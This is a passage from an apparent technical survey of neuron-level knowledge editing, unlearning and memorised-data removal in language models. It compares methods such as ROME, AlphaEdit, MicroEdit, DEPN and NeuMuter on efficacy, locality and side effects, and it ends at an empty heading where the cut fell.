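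This only partly answers Hase and colleagues. In the two Llama models, editing random neurons worked almost as reliably as editing selected ones, which fits the idea that a change in one place can override a fact stored elsewhere. When FiNE was restricted to a single layer of Llama 2, efficacy was at least 99% in all five layers tested, which is also consistent with that idea. The choice of layer did affect side effects, with locality rising from 80% in layer 5 to 95% in layer 25. ROME also edits Llama 2 in layer 5, but its locality was only 49%, so the choice of layer can't explain all of FiNE's advantage.

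The locality test also favours FiNE because fewer than 1% of the test's prompts are about a subject other than the edited one. FiNE edits neurons that promote the old answer, and the neuron that promotes "Delhi" and "Mumbai" is presumably active for other Indian citizens too. After an edit that makes Hegde a citizen of Terengganu, a Malaysian state, the same neuron might push the model towards "Terengganu" for other Indian actresses. ROME's changes depend mainly on the subject, so its main risk is to other facts about that subject. FiNE's changes depend more on the answer, so a fair comparison would also need CounterFact's neighbouring-subject test.

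FiNE lowers the quality of the model's text too. Llama 2's fluency score, which falls when the model repeats itself, dropped from 583 to 542 after a FiNE edit, but only to 577 after a ROME edit. FiNE also scored below ROME in the other two models. Without the rule that protects the last three layers, FiNE's score in Llama 2 fell to 408.

### Adding a neuron for each mistake

Another way to limit the damage is to leave existing neurons alone. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer-Patcher*, freeze the whole model and add one neuron to the last feed-forward layer for each mistake. If a generated answer contains several wrong tokens, each gets its own neuron. The layer's output becomes

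FF(x) + mₚvₚ, where mₚ = f(x · kₚ + bₚ).

The number bₚ sets how close a match the new neuron needs before it activates. The method doesn't need to search existing neurons, but training has to find an input vector kₚ that responds to the mistake and to very little else. Training therefore rewards a high activation on the mistaken input and penalises activation on 40,000 running states saved from other examples. It also adjusts the output vector vₚ to produce the right answer. Because the neuron is in the last layer, no later layer can cancel its effect.

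Huang and colleagues tested this on BART-base, a model with 139 million parameters, after training it to answer ZsRE questions. In runs averaging about 139 mistakes, over 99% of the corrections worked, and 82% carried over to paraphrases. At the end of a run, 99% of the corrections still held, and accuracy on the test questions was 99.6% of its original level. Without the penalty based on saved states, test accuracy fell to 15% of its original level, so preserving accuracy depends almost entirely on training the neuron when to stay inactive.

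Over a single run of 2,308 edits, 97% of the corrections held, test accuracy stayed at 95% of its original level, and the model grew by 4.5%. Huang and colleagues suggest using the added neurons as a quick repair, then fine-tuning the original model on the accumulated mistakes and removing those neurons.

They compared their method with fine-tuning, trained editing networks and an external memory, but not with ROME or MEMIT. Yao and colleagues got less encouraging results on GPT-J, where the method's locality on CounterFact was only 8%. On the same model and dataset, ROME kept the true answer ahead of the edited one for 79% of neighbouring-subject prompts, against 83% before editing. ROME's measure is easier to satisfy than leaving the answer unchanged, but the gap is very wide. This is likely in part because CounterFact prompts about the same relation often have similar wording and produce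 similar running states. A neuron trained to recognise one of these prompts may respond to the others, unless the saved states include enough of them.

### Long runs of edits

Editors that alter existing neurons can also damage earlier edits when they make new ones. Pan and colleagues made between 100 and 800 edits to GPT-J. ROME already performed poorly at 100, while FiNE kept working, though less well than on single edits.

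In *MicroEdit*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) attribute part of this problem to polysemantic neurons. They compared the neurons that ten randomly chosen facts activated in Llama 3 8B and found an overlap of up to 18% even between unrelated facts, such as one about potassium in bananas and one about the Sun in geocentric models.

MicroEdit inserts a sparse autoencoder into the language model and edits the autoencoder's units, leaving the language model itself frozen. The autoencoder is a separately trained network that represents the model's running state as a combination of a few directions chosen from a very large set, each meant to stand for one concept. In Llama 3, Wang and colleagues insert it at layer 30 of 32. It has about 131,000 units, and only the 192 most active contribute to its output at any token. An edit changes the output vectors of those 192 units, about 790,000 weights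 per token position.

The autoencoder reproduces the running state imperfectly, so passing every input through it would damage unrelated answers. MicroEdit therefore trains the autoencoder so that its output is unusually close to its input for edited prompts. When the model later reads a prompt, MicroEdit measures the distance between the autoencoder's input and output. It uses the output only if that distance is below a threshold, and otherwise leaves the running state unchanged.

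The following results are for ZsRE facts edited one after another in Llama 3, with efficacy first and locality second.

| Number of edits | ROME | MEMIT | MicroEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% / 96% | 88% / 100% | 100% / 95% |
| 10 | 42% / 19% | 77% / 98% | 93% / 95% |
| 100 | 7% / 1% | 76% / 89% | 89% / 97% |
| 1,000 | 2% / 1% | 0% / 0% | 87% / 100% |

MicroEdit does far better than ROME and MEMIT over long sequences of edits, but the comparison puts those two at a disadvantage. ROME was designed to edit one fact at a time, and MEMIT can store many facts in one batch instead of a long sequence. After a single edit to Mistral 7B, MicroEdit succeeded on only 68% of paraphrases, against 83% for ROME and 85% for MEMIT. In Llama 3, MicroEdit's success on paraphrases fell from 92% after one edit to 65% after 1,000 and 47% after 10,000. Its efficacy after 10,000 edits was 72%.

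The perfect locality after 1,000 edits depends heavily on the switch. When Wang and colleagues removed it, locality fell to 67% while efficacy hardly changed. ZsRE's unrelated questions may also be easier for the switch to recognise than questions about neighbouring subjects. Without a limit on the number of active units, efficacy fell from 87% to 27%, partly because the distances that control the switch became hard to regulate. *Edit Less, Achieve More* is also designed for long runs of edits, but it masks updates to the model's own neurons instead of adding a network.

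### What changes when an edit succeeds

Efficacy and locality measure a model's answers without showing how the edit produces them. Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, looked inside GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B after edits with ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning and in-context editing, which puts the new fact in the prompt. They defined the contribution of a component to an answer as

contribution = log P(answer, with the component's output added) − log P(answer, without it).

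They computed this at the last token of the prompt, then subtracted the unedited model's contribution from the edited model's. For each method, they averaged the differences over about 50 successful edits and compared the result with that for about 50 failed edits. The underlying attribution technique can score individual neurons, but they report totals for the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer.

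In successful edits, most of the added support for the new answer came from attention in the middle and later layers. Feed-forward layers added almost none in GPT-2 XL and a modest amount in Llama 2. Both attention and feed-forward layers reduced support for the old answer, mainly in the middle of the model. The pattern was broadly similar for all four methods.

After ROME edits a feed-forward matrix, attention does most of the promoting of the new fact. This is because ROME acts at the subject's last token, and the model uses attention to carry the altered information from there to the end of the prompt. The result therefore doesn't show that attention stores the new fact. FiNE was not tested, and it could well produce a different pattern, since it selects neurons for their direct effect at the prompt's last token.

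Cao and colleagues also altered attention and feed-forward outputs directly, without changing any weights. In layers 15 to 40 of GPT-2 XL, altering attention outputs produced the new answer in 98% of cases, while altering feed-forward outputs did so in only 3%. The low feed-forward result is specific to their intervention, since ROME and FiNE succeed by changing feed-forward weights alone.

A model may still hold the old fact even when it gives the old answer less support. Another test used a prompt that challenged the new answer and included an instruction to think again, without mentioning the old answer. ROME's edits survived in 36% of cases in GPT-2 XL and 3% in Llama 2. This is only weak evidence that the old fact remains, since the prompt is practically an instruction to give a different answer. But it shows how easily a later sentence can undo an edit that scored 100% on efficacy.

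## General ability after many edits

Efficacy and locality scores come from short questions about facts. Someone who corrects a model hundreds of times also needs it to still do arithmetic, follow arguments and write in sentences, but editing papers rarely tested these abilities before 2024.

Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, edited GPT-2 XL and two seven-billion-parameter Llama models with facts from ZsRE, then tested them on eight tasks unrelated to the edits, such as summarising chats and finding names in news text. With ROME, scores fluctuated and drifted downwards as the edits accumulated. MEMIT and MEND (which trains a second network to produce the weight changes) can store many facts in one step, but scores mostly fell as the number of facts per step grew.

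The worst result came from the updating method of Dai and colleagues, the only method in the study that edits selected neurons. It adds multiples of word vectors to the output vectors of a fact's knowledge neurons. A single edit changed less than 1% of the parameters but brought scores on all eight tasks close to zero, so limiting an edit to a few neurons does not by itself protect a model's general ability. This is surprising because erasing 20 neurons in BERT raised perplexity on other relations by at most 10%. Gu and colleagues analysed causes only for ROME, so the reason is uncertain. The added word vectors may have been far too large for these models. If a neuron is active on most text, an oversized output vector will push the same word into everything the model writes.

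Whole-matrix edits can also fail suddenly. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) reports an experiment that used ROME to edit GPT-J, starting from a fresh copy of the model for each CounterFact fact. Some of these single edits caused extremely high perplexity, and a model with high perplexity could write only meaningless text. Perplexity is therefore a useful warning sign, since computing it after every edit takes far less time than running a set of benchmarks.

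### What the tests can detect

Researchers now tend to repeat a set of standard tests at intervals during a long run of edits. Besides GSM8K and MMLU, the set often includes RTE and MNLI, in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Natural Questions contains factual questions without supporting text, while BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions about a given passage. Several studies also use tests from the GLUE collection, including SST-2 (whether a film review is positive), CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical) and MRPC (whether two sentences mean the same thing).

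Edited models often score close to zero on these tests. RTE has only two possible answers, so random guessing would score about 50%, and a model that scores 0% has probably stopped giving usable answers. The tests are therefore very good at detecting a broken model.

### Results from long runs

*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, June 2026) tested an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that reasons at length before it answers, measuring its accuracy on mathematics problems and other benchmarks after 10 and 100 edits. ROME lowered average accuracy by 2.7 points after 10 edits and to nearly zero after 100. MEND lowered it to zero after only 10. AlphaEdit, which confines each edit to directions the model hardly uses for ordinary text, kept accuracy close to the original even after 100 edits, and slightly above it on some tests.

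AlphaEdit still did damage that didn't show up in the reasoning tests. After a sequence of ZsRE edits, the same model's score on unrelated factual questions fell by about half, from 15.5% to 8%, while its mathematics was almost unaffected. Ren and colleagues call the factual score "locality", but it looks like plain accuracy, since the unedited model doesn't get 100%.

Liu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres*, made 15,000 edits to Llama 3 8B. They tested it on GSM8K, RTE, Natural Questions and BoolQ after every 1,000 edits up to 5,000, and then at 10,000 and 15,000. With their method, SPHERE, the model kept its original performance on all four tests through all 15,000 edits. Scores fell towards zero with the methods they compared it to, including AlphaEdit. They stopped at 5,000 edits for Qwen2.5 7B because beyond that every method left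 the model worse than it was before editing.

SPHERE's flat curves also don't reflect a drop in accuracy on subjects close to the edited ones. After 15,000 CounterFact edits with SPHERE, Llama 3's accuracy on these neighbouring subjects had fallen from 18% to 5%. With AlphaEdit, it was 0.6%. On ZsRE, SPHERE's score rose from 38% to 45%, so the two datasets differ here, as they did for single edits.

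Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ManiEdit*, edited longer texts instead of single facts. They made 500 edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one text at a time, and tested it after every 100. This is how the model did with their own method, also called ManiEdit:

| Test | Score from guessing | Before editing | After 500 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 50% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| CoLA | 50% | 83.6% | 82.5% |
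| MRPC | 50% | 76.5% | 76.5% |
| RTE | 50% | 81.2% | 81.9% |
| MNLI | 33% | 82.8% | 77.4% |
| MMLU | 25% | 70.4% | 64.9% |

ManiEdit's losses on MNLI and MMLU are noticeable, but the rival methods did far more damage. AnyEdit, an earlier method for long texts that builds on AlphaEdit, left the model with 9.5% on MMLU and near zero on the GLUE tests after 100 edits. With MOSE, which multiplies the weights by a matrix instead of adding to them, RTE accuracy fell to 45.5% after 200 edits and 4% after 500. ManiEdit's edits succeeded only in part. On the questions they targeted, Qwen's answers scored 38% to 39% on ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording an answer shares with the target text.

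All of these long runs used methods that rewrite whole matrices. None of the three studies tested FiNE, so they don't show whether small, trained changes to selected neurons would do less harm over hundreds of edits.

### Why studies disagree

Gu and colleagues proposed a remedy called RECT, which keeps only the weight changes that are largest relative to the original weights and cancels the rest. Keeping 40% of the changes preserved over 94% of editing performance, and general ability held up better on most tasks, though not on sentiment analysis. They left open whether RECT would work for longer runs of edits, and in tests by Ren and colleagues it did not. The DeepSeek model lost 8.4 points after only 10 edits with RECT, three times as much as with ROME, and its accuracy was near zero after 100.

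AlphaEdit's results vary even within one study. Liu, Gu and colleagues found that after 15,000 edits to Llama 3, AlphaEdit's efficacy was 87% on ZsRE and 4% on CounterFact. Part of the reason may be that ZsRE's answers are easier to teach, since the unedited model already gave 35% of them, compared with 0.5% of CounterFact's, which are deliberately false. But this can't fully explain the gap, because AlphaEdit scored 42% and 44% on the two datasets after 5,000 edits to Qwen2.5. Ren and colleagues also found AlphaEdit sensitive to its settings and to the model's architecture.

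The number of edits is a poor guide to how demanding a test is. SPHERE's 15,000 edits came in batches of 100, so the weights changed 150 times. ManiEdit's 500 edits changed them 500 times, and each edit had to store a long text. Some methods also depend heavily on batch size. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, found that MEMIT worked best on Llama 3 when it stored all the facts in a single batch, and got sharply worse as the batches shrank. FT-M, a form of constrained fine-tuning, showed the opposite pattern and worked best one fact at a time. Using the same batch size for every method will therefore favour some methods over others.

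### Why damage accumulates

Each edit adds to weights that earlier edits have already altered, so the matrix moves steadily further from its trained values. Gu and colleagues measured this for ROME on GPT-2 XL. After one edit, 20% of the weights in the edited matrix had changed by more than 7.7% of their original value, and after 15 edits, 73% had. The total absolute change was about seven times as large after 15 edits as after one. If the edits changed the weights in random directions, they would partly cancel, and the total would be only about four times as large as after one edit. The edits may therefore be changing the weights partly in the same directions, although a few unusually large edits could have the same effect.

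A whole-matrix edit can also interfere with earlier edited facts that have similar activations. Liu, Zhang and colleagues measured how strongly each of 500 updates acted on the activations of all the earlier edits together, relative to its effect on the activations of its own edit. The median ratio was 9 when earlier edits had no protection. Halfway through the run there are about 250 earlier texts, so if the effect were spread evenly, a new edit would disturb each of them a little more than half as strongly as it changed its own target.

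Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to store 100 facts in Llama 3, in five batches of 20. The first batch of edits worked well initially, but became much less effective as the researchers added the others. Later batches were also progressively less effective when first added.

Ren and colleagues offer a more general explanation. A layer's outputs vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, and the same absolute change is relatively much larger in a quiet direction. They define the relative change in direction k as

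Rₖ = |cₖ| / (typical size of the layer's output in direction k),

where cₖ is the change that the edit makes in that direction. Suppose an edit adds 0.02 to two directions, one with a typical size of 5 and one with a typical size of 0.01. R is 0.004 in the first, which is negligible, and 2 in the second, where the edit now outweighs the original signal. If successive edits push the same way, R grows in proportion to their number. In Llama 3.1 8B the largest and smallest directions differ in scale by a factor of millions, so there are plenty of fragile ones.

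The link between distortion and behaviour is the weak point. Ren and colleagues don't assume that the quiet directions carry anything the model needs, and a large relative change to a useless signal would do no harm. They find that larger values of R go with worse editing scores for ROME and MEMIT, with correlations of −0.86 and −0.96 for efficacy. But distortion and failures both increase with the number of edits, so some correlation was almost inevitable. For AlphaEdit, the correlation was only −0.20, which is not statistically significant.

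### Null-space projection

The main remedy is to restrict where an edit can act. As before, let W be the matrix of output vectors and m the list of a layer's activations for some input, so that the layer's output is Wm. AlphaEdit first collects activations from a large sample of text that the edit should not affect. It then builds a projection matrix P that removes every direction these activations use and keeps only the directions they don't, which mathematicians call the null space. Instead of adding an update Δ to the weights, it adds ΔP. For a protected input m₀, Pm₀ is zero, so

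(W + ΔP)m₀ = Wm₀ + Δ(Pm₀) = Wm₀.

The output is exactly what it was, however large Δ is. Any other input m splits into a part p that lies in the protected directions and a remainder q, and

(W + ΔP)m = Wm + Δ(Pp + Pq) = Wm + Δq.

The edit therefore changes an unprotected input in proportion to whatever the sample failed to cover.

Suppose a layer has three neurons and the protected text activates only the first two. P then blocks any change to their output vectors, so the edit can alter only the third neuron's. If the fact to be edited has activations (2, 1, 1), the edit works only through the third neuron's activation of 1. The edit doesn't affect an input with activations (5, 3, 0), even if that input never appeared in the sample, because it activates only the first two neurons. An input with activations (0, 0, 3) receives the edit at three times its intended strength. Projection in this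 example amounts to editing one chosen neuron, but in a real model the directions that the protected text doesn't use are mixtures of thousands of neurons, so a projected edit still changes nearly all the output vectors in the layer.

Real activations also have at least a small component in every direction. AlphaEdit therefore treats a direction as unused if its strength in the sample falls below a threshold, so the protection is only approximate. A higher threshold leaves more room for edits but lets each edit have more effect on how the model processes the protected text.

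SPHERE adds a second projection, which weakens the part of an update that lies along the strongest directions of the weight matrix itself. It takes one extra line of code and 3% to 7% of the editing time. The idea came from measuring how evenly the matrix's rows spread out in different directions. Liu, Gu and colleagues found that editing failures coincided with sharp changes in this spread, and that AlphaEdit and MEMIT made the rows bunch together over 15,000 edits. They call the rows neurons, but each row holds the weights that feed one number of the running state rather than a hidden unit, so SPHERE is also a whole-matrix method.

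ManiEdit uses projection mainly to protect earlier edits, which cut the median interference between edits from 9 to 0.3. For ordinary text, it uses a softer penalty that discourages changes in heavily used directions without forbidding them. When Liu, Zhang and colleagues replaced the penalty with a projection like AlphaEdit's, too few directions were left for new edits, and a score for how closely answers matched the target text in meaning fell from 77 to 44 on Qwen2.5 and from 76 to 8 on Llama 3.

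ManiEdit could also run out of unprotected directions. The edited layer in Qwen2.5 has 18,944 neurons and therefore as many independent directions. The 500 texts used up to 1,427 of them. At that rate, ManiEdit would have protected every direction after about 6,600 texts, although texts that share directions would use them up more slowly. Liu, Zhang and colleagues report results for at most 1,000 edits, when performance was still close to its level at 500.

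### Projection used for unlearning

UUE, an unlearning method introduced in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026), applies the same idea. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and inserts a small matrix, called an adapter, after the feed-forward layer in six or seven middle layers. UUE therefore acts on a layer's whole output rather than on selected neurons. Each adapter starts as the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and removing the adapters restores the original model.

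To choose the change, UUE first finds a small addition to the layer's output that would make the model more confident in the answer it should forget. It then trains the adapter to produce roughly the opposite of the resulting vector. This doesn't specify what the model should write instead, as teaching it to refuse would. A projection built from retained text limits the side effects. If γ is the threshold for treating a direction as unused, the total change to the retained outputs is at most √γ times the size of the adapter's change.

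The projection also limits forgetting. If the material to be forgotten uses only directions that the retained text also uses, no projected update can affect it. In practice, the directions overlap only partly, which leaves room for some forgetting. On a small TOFU task with the model Phi-1.5B, UUE reduced overlap with the forgotten answers from 0.95 to 0.32, while the benchmark's model utility score fell only from 0.521 to 0.520. But some of the answers about forgotten authors were not proper sentences, a problem the utility score doesn't measure because it is computed on other questions. Asked where one author was born, the model replied, "I can't reliably the birthplace."

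Hazardous knowledge was harder to separate from general knowledge. WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions on topics such as biological weapons and hacking. On its biology questions, UUE lowered the accuracy of Zephyr-7B from 64% to 37%, where guessing would give 25%. MMLU accuracy fell from 61% to 49%. The model therefore lost about 70% of its above-guessing accuracy on hazardous biology and a third on MMLU. The retained text came from Wikipedia articles, which would probably protect least the subjects close to the hazardous ones, and the MMLU scores focused on those subjects. The larger Yi-34B-Chat did better, with biology accuracy falling from 75% to 45% and MMLU only from 73% to 71%.

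Sample size also matters. In the TOFU experiment, utility stayed stable when the experimenters moderately reduced the amount of Wikipedia text, but declined when they used much less. Forgetting was almost the same throughout, so testing only for forgetting would not have revealed that the protection had failed.

### Lenient tests of success

Users accept these side effects in order to correct a model's errors, but how often edits succeed is often overstated. Yang and colleagues took 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering datasets and tried to correct those each model got wrong. With one edit at a time on Llama 2, six methods succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, compared with about 96% in the usual tests of editing. The new questions were only slightly harder. On ZsRE itself, the average success rate across three models fell from 96% to 44% when they changed the way they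 tested.

The largest problems come from giving the model information about the correct answer during the test. Suppose the edit should make a model answer "Horacio Coppola". With teacher forcing, the tester supplies "Horacio" whatever the model wrote, then checks whether the model continues with "Coppola". The test also cuts off the output at the length of the correct answer, so anything the model would add afterwards doesn't count. In one case, an edited model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics, then kept repeating the name.

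Yang and colleagues changed these conditions separately on Llama 3 with 3,000 questions. The table lists their results in order, with each row keeping the changes above it, and the scores fall as the changes accumulate. The WISE method stores edits in an added memory.

| Test conditions | ROME | MEMIT | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test of editing | 98.5% | 96.5% | 90.8% |
| Instructions precede the question | 93.0% | 90.7% | 83.8% |
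| Model continues from its own words | 85.1% | 78.6% | 59.2% |
| A second model judges the whole answer | 78.3% | 70.4% | 48.2% |
| Model decides when to stop | 55.6% | 52.9% | 10.8% |

The last step is perhaps a little harsh, since a user could still learn something from a correct answer followed by nonsense. In practice, though, users can't stop the model right where the correct answer ends.

Long runs of edits did far worse under the realistic test. After 1,000 edits made one at a time, average success was 9.3% across three models. FT-M averaged 40.5%, and the other methods averaged about 3%. But FT-M also damaged unrelated knowledge, scoring between 0.4% and 20% on locality. GRACE, which keeps its edits in a separate store, corrected about 2% of the questions and had perfect locality, largely because it left the model's answers unchanged. ROME corrected 0.1%, even though Yang and colleagues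 used a later version that fixes an inconsistency in the original code.

Ren and colleagues tested AlphaEdit by letting the edited model write its own answers and using a second model to judge them. After the full run of ZsRE edits, AlphaEdit succeeded on 69% of them in Llama 3.1 8B and 46% in the DeepSeek reasoning model. After some edits, the DeepSeek model produced the right next word, but its reasoning then returned to the old fact or included a made-up explanation for the new one.

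A much simpler method beat every weight-editing method in the same study. It stores new facts as text, looks up the relevant ones for each question and adds them to the prompt. On the DeepSeek model, it succeeded 90% of the time and left the score on unrelated questions unchanged, but answers were slower. This is a strong reason not to edit the weights when the goal is to keep a model's facts up to date. The method doesn't help someone who wants information removed, because the old knowledge is still in the model.

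## Removing private data and memorised text with neuron masks

When a model has memorised someone's phone number, the goal is to stop it from reproducing that exact string. Success is easier to define than it is for a fact, because a number with three wrong digits doesn't count as a leak.

### DEPN and privacy neurons

In *DEPN*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) adapted the search for knowledge neurons to the task of removing private data and memorised text. They fine-tuned BERT-base on emails from the energy company Enron. They then tried to remove 20 phone numbers and 20 names that the model had memorised, as well as 100 randomly chosen sentences.

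DEPN scores neurons with integrated gradients, as Dai and colleagues did. Because a phone number is several tokens long, DEPN computes the gradients for the sum of the log probabilities of all its tokens instead of the probability of one word. To remove many strings at once, it counts how many strings each neuron scores highly on, and sets the activations of the neurons with the highest counts to zero. For the 20 phone numbers, it zeroed 200 of BERT's 36,864 neurons.

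Wu and colleagues measured leakage of phone numbers with a standard score called exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of possible strings) − log₂(rank of the true string).

An exposure of 10 means the model ranks the true number in the top 1/1,024 of all candidates, and each extra point halves that fraction. Ranking the candidates at random would give an average exposure of about 1.4. The table includes a model trained with differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit what the model learns from any single example.

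| Model | Exposure of phone numbers | Perplexity on the chosen sentences | Perplexity on other Enron emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT before training on Enron | 1.6 | 10.1 | 25.2 |
| BERT trained on Enron | 15.7 | 2.3 | 3.07 |
| The same model after DEPN | 9.8 | 3.7 | 3.11 |
| BERT trained with differential privacy | 3.1 | 8.8 | 5.43 |

DEPN hardly affected the model's predictions on other emails, and it took less than 5% of the time needed for fine-tuning. But it left a lot of the private data in place. The typical phone number moved from the top 1 in 55,000 candidates to the top 1 in 880, which would still help an attacker a great deal. The score for names barely changed.

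Part of the effect also depended little on finding the right neurons. Zeroing 200 random neurons lowered exposure from 15.5 to 12.5, just over half the drop that DEPN achieved in the same comparison, and perplexity on other emails stayed at 3.07. Exact recall of a long number seems fragile, so many small changes to a model will weaken it.

The protection also depended on the wording of the prompt. When the prompt began "Contact me at", as in the training emails, exposure fell from 12.5 to 9.8. With "My phone number is", it fell only from 13.4 to 13.0. Wu and colleagues cite the drop in exposure for every prompt as evidence of robustness, but the protection would barely hinder an attacker who tries a few different wordings.

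DEPN did worst on large batches. To remove 1,000 phone numbers, it zeroed 2,000 neurons, which lowered exposure only from 8.3 to 8.0 and raised perplexity on other emails by 24%. For batches of this size, *Private Memorization Editing* (2025) proposes rewriting the feed-forward layers that contribute most to each memorised item instead of zeroing neurons.

### Leakage of other people's data

Operators usually learn about only some of the strings their model has memorised. Wu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Privacy Seesaw in Large Language Models*, tested what DEPN does to the others. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on the Enron emails, which contain 27,450 phone numbers. They counted 93 of these as memorised because their exposure was above 15, and applied DEPN to the 22 that were easiest to extract.

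Twenty of those 22 numbers became less exposed, and none became more exposed. Among the 27,357 numbers that the model had not memorised, average exposure fell slightly, from 8.6 to 8.3, but 977 numbers became more exposed. Wu and colleagues call this the privacy seesaw. The count doesn't distinguish a number that gained a fraction of a point from one that became easy to extract, and almost any change to a model would presumably raise some of 27,000 scores a little. Repeating the count after masking random neurons would have shown how much of the seesaw comes from DEPN itself. Still, an operator who checked only the 22 targeted numbers would have missed these increases.

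Zeroing more neurons meant that fewer memorised numbers became more exposed, but it made the model worse at predicting other emails. With roughly ten neurons zeroed, 36 of the 93 numbers became more exposed and only 25 became less exposed. With about 2,500 zeroed, none became more exposed, but perplexity on other emails rose from 8.8 to 16.7.

The follow-up method, APNEAP, shifts the neurons' activations instead of zeroing them. It calculates the shift from the average difference between a neuron's activation on private texts and on the same texts with a harmless placeholder, such as a phone number made of zeros. With about 2,500 neurons, perplexity was only 10.2, and exposure was 2.7, compared with 8.2 for zeroing. APNEAP also has GPT-4 write imitation private records, so that the search for neurons covers more than the known leaks. In the main comparison, none of the 93 memorised numbers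 became more exposed, but that count excludes the numbers that accounted for nearly all of the seesaw. APNEAP applies the shift at run time, so anyone with the weights can run the model without it.

### From scores to learned masks

An attribution score measures one neuron at a time, but these methods switch off hundreds together. A learned mask avoids this mismatch by multiplying every neuron's activation by an adjustable number between 0 and 1. Ordinary training finds a combination of these numbers that has the desired effect, while the model's own weights stay frozen.

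Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Learnable Privacy Neurons Localization in Language Models*, trained such masks on GPT-Neo, a family of small open models. They alternated between making the private tokens less likely and keeping the rest of the training text likely, with a penalty on the number of neurons switched off. On Enron data, the 1.3-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 52% to 18% on private tokens and from 67% to 63% on general text.

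In a separate test on court records, removing nearly all the private data required switching off about 3.5% of the neurons, but accuracy on general text began to fall at 2%. Masks for different sets of the same kind of data, such as dates, also overlapped heavily, so a mask trained to remove some people's details may affect the same kind of details about everyone else.

### NeuMuter

This approach needs a supply of the original training text to protect the model's other abilities. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Memories, Muting Neurons*, point out that developers often can't keep that text, because of storage costs and privacy. Their method, NeuMuter, needs only the text to be forgotten. Training adjusts the mask values to minimise

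L = log P(forget set) + λD + ηR.

The first term is the total log probability of the tokens in the forget set, so minimising it makes those texts less likely. On its own, this would also weaken neurons that the model needs for grammar. NeuMuter therefore uses BERT to write five "neighbours" of each text. BERT hides each token in turn and replaces it with its own prediction, which tends to preserve the text's general form but lose the specific details. D measures how far the masked model's predictions on these neighbours differ from the original model's. R is the expected share of neurons with a mask value of zero, so minimising it keeps the selection small. Hou and colleagues set λ to 500 and η to 5, which weights the neighbours heavily.

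NeuMuter then keeps the mask values of the neurons it has weakened most, about 1% of the total, and resets all the others to 1. Because it uses the learned values as scaling factors, a neuron that matters only slightly to the forgotten text can keep most of its strength. An operator can save the change in the weights by shortening the neurons' output vectors. A mask value of exactly zero removes a vector, but any other value leaves it pointing in the same direction, so someone with the weights could in principle lengthen it again.

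Hou and colleagues tested NeuMuter on three GPT-Neo models. In most tests the forget set was 32 passages of 200 tokens each, from a public collection of text that these models are known to have memorised. They used two main measures of forgetting. Memorisation accuracy is the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly when given the true text up to that point. Extraction likelihood measures how many ten-token sequences in the model's own continuation also appear in the true one, averaged over different starting points. They applied each method until both scores fell below the averages for 10,000 passages the model had never seen. Using these averages takes less compute than retraining a reference model, and it let them compare the methods' side effects at a similar level of forgetting.

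Four of the other methods fine-tune the whole model. Gradient ascent trains it to predict the forget set badly, and a selective version does this only for the passages that remain most strongly memorised. Task arithmetic fine-tunes a copy on the forget set, then subtracts the resulting weight changes from the original. Deliberate imagination trains the model to prefer other tokens to the memorised ones. A fifth method zeroes neurons chosen with integrated gradients, much as DEPN does. The table gives perplexity on ordinary text, averaged over two collections.

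| Method | GPT-Neo 125M | GPT-Neo 2.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 638 | 5.2 million |
| Selective gradient ascent | 804 | 299 |
| Task arithmetic | 120 | 24.2 |
| Deliberate imagination | 39.9 | 16.9 |
| Zeroing by integrated gradients | 201 | 341 |
| NeuMuter | 39.2 | 16.5 |

NeuMuter did far less damage than gradient ascent, but only slightly less than deliberate imagination, which fine-tunes the whole model, so full fine-tuning doesn't have to ruin a model. NeuMuter's clearer advantages are that it trains only about 0.01% as many parameters as the 1.3B model has and finishes in under ten minutes. It also did much better than zeroing, but this doesn't prove that rescaling is the reason, because the two methods also choose their neurons differently and only NeuMuter uses the neighbours.

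Average accuracy on nine standard multiple-choice and word-prediction tests fell by 0.4% in the smallest model and 0.1% in the largest. With 256 passages to forget, the 1.3B model still scored 49%, about one point below the original. However, guessing would score roughly 31% on these tests, so the models were weak to begin with and their scores had limited room to fall.

Many of the selected neurons were probably unnecessary. The masks selected more neurons in the early layers, but in the 1.3B model, applying only the first ten layers' masks lowered memorisation accuracy by 2%, while applying the later layers' masks lowered it by 55%. Masking eight important layers worked as well as masking every layer.

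Some passages also remained detectable. A membership inference attack uses how well the model predicts a text to guess whether it was in the training data, so a forgotten text should have about the same loss as an unseen one. After NeuMuter, 19 of the 32 passages in the 1.3B model had a loss within 0.5 of the level for unseen text, and four were more than 1.0 away. Selective gradient ascent brought 15 passages within 0.5, and plain gradient ascent brought 7.

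Newer work tests more thoroughly whether a passage is still recoverable. In *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) generate 21 continuations of each prompt, some with random sampling, and count a passage as recovered if any of them closely matches it. Their method edits a neuron's output vector to reduce its support for a single token while changing its effect on other tokens as little as possible. After at most five edits per passage, 24% of 634 passages memorised by the seven-billion-parameter OLMo model were still recoverable, compared with 32% for the closest earlier method. They aim only to suppress a known continuation of a known prompt, and don't claim to remove the information behind it.

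### Planting text in known neurons

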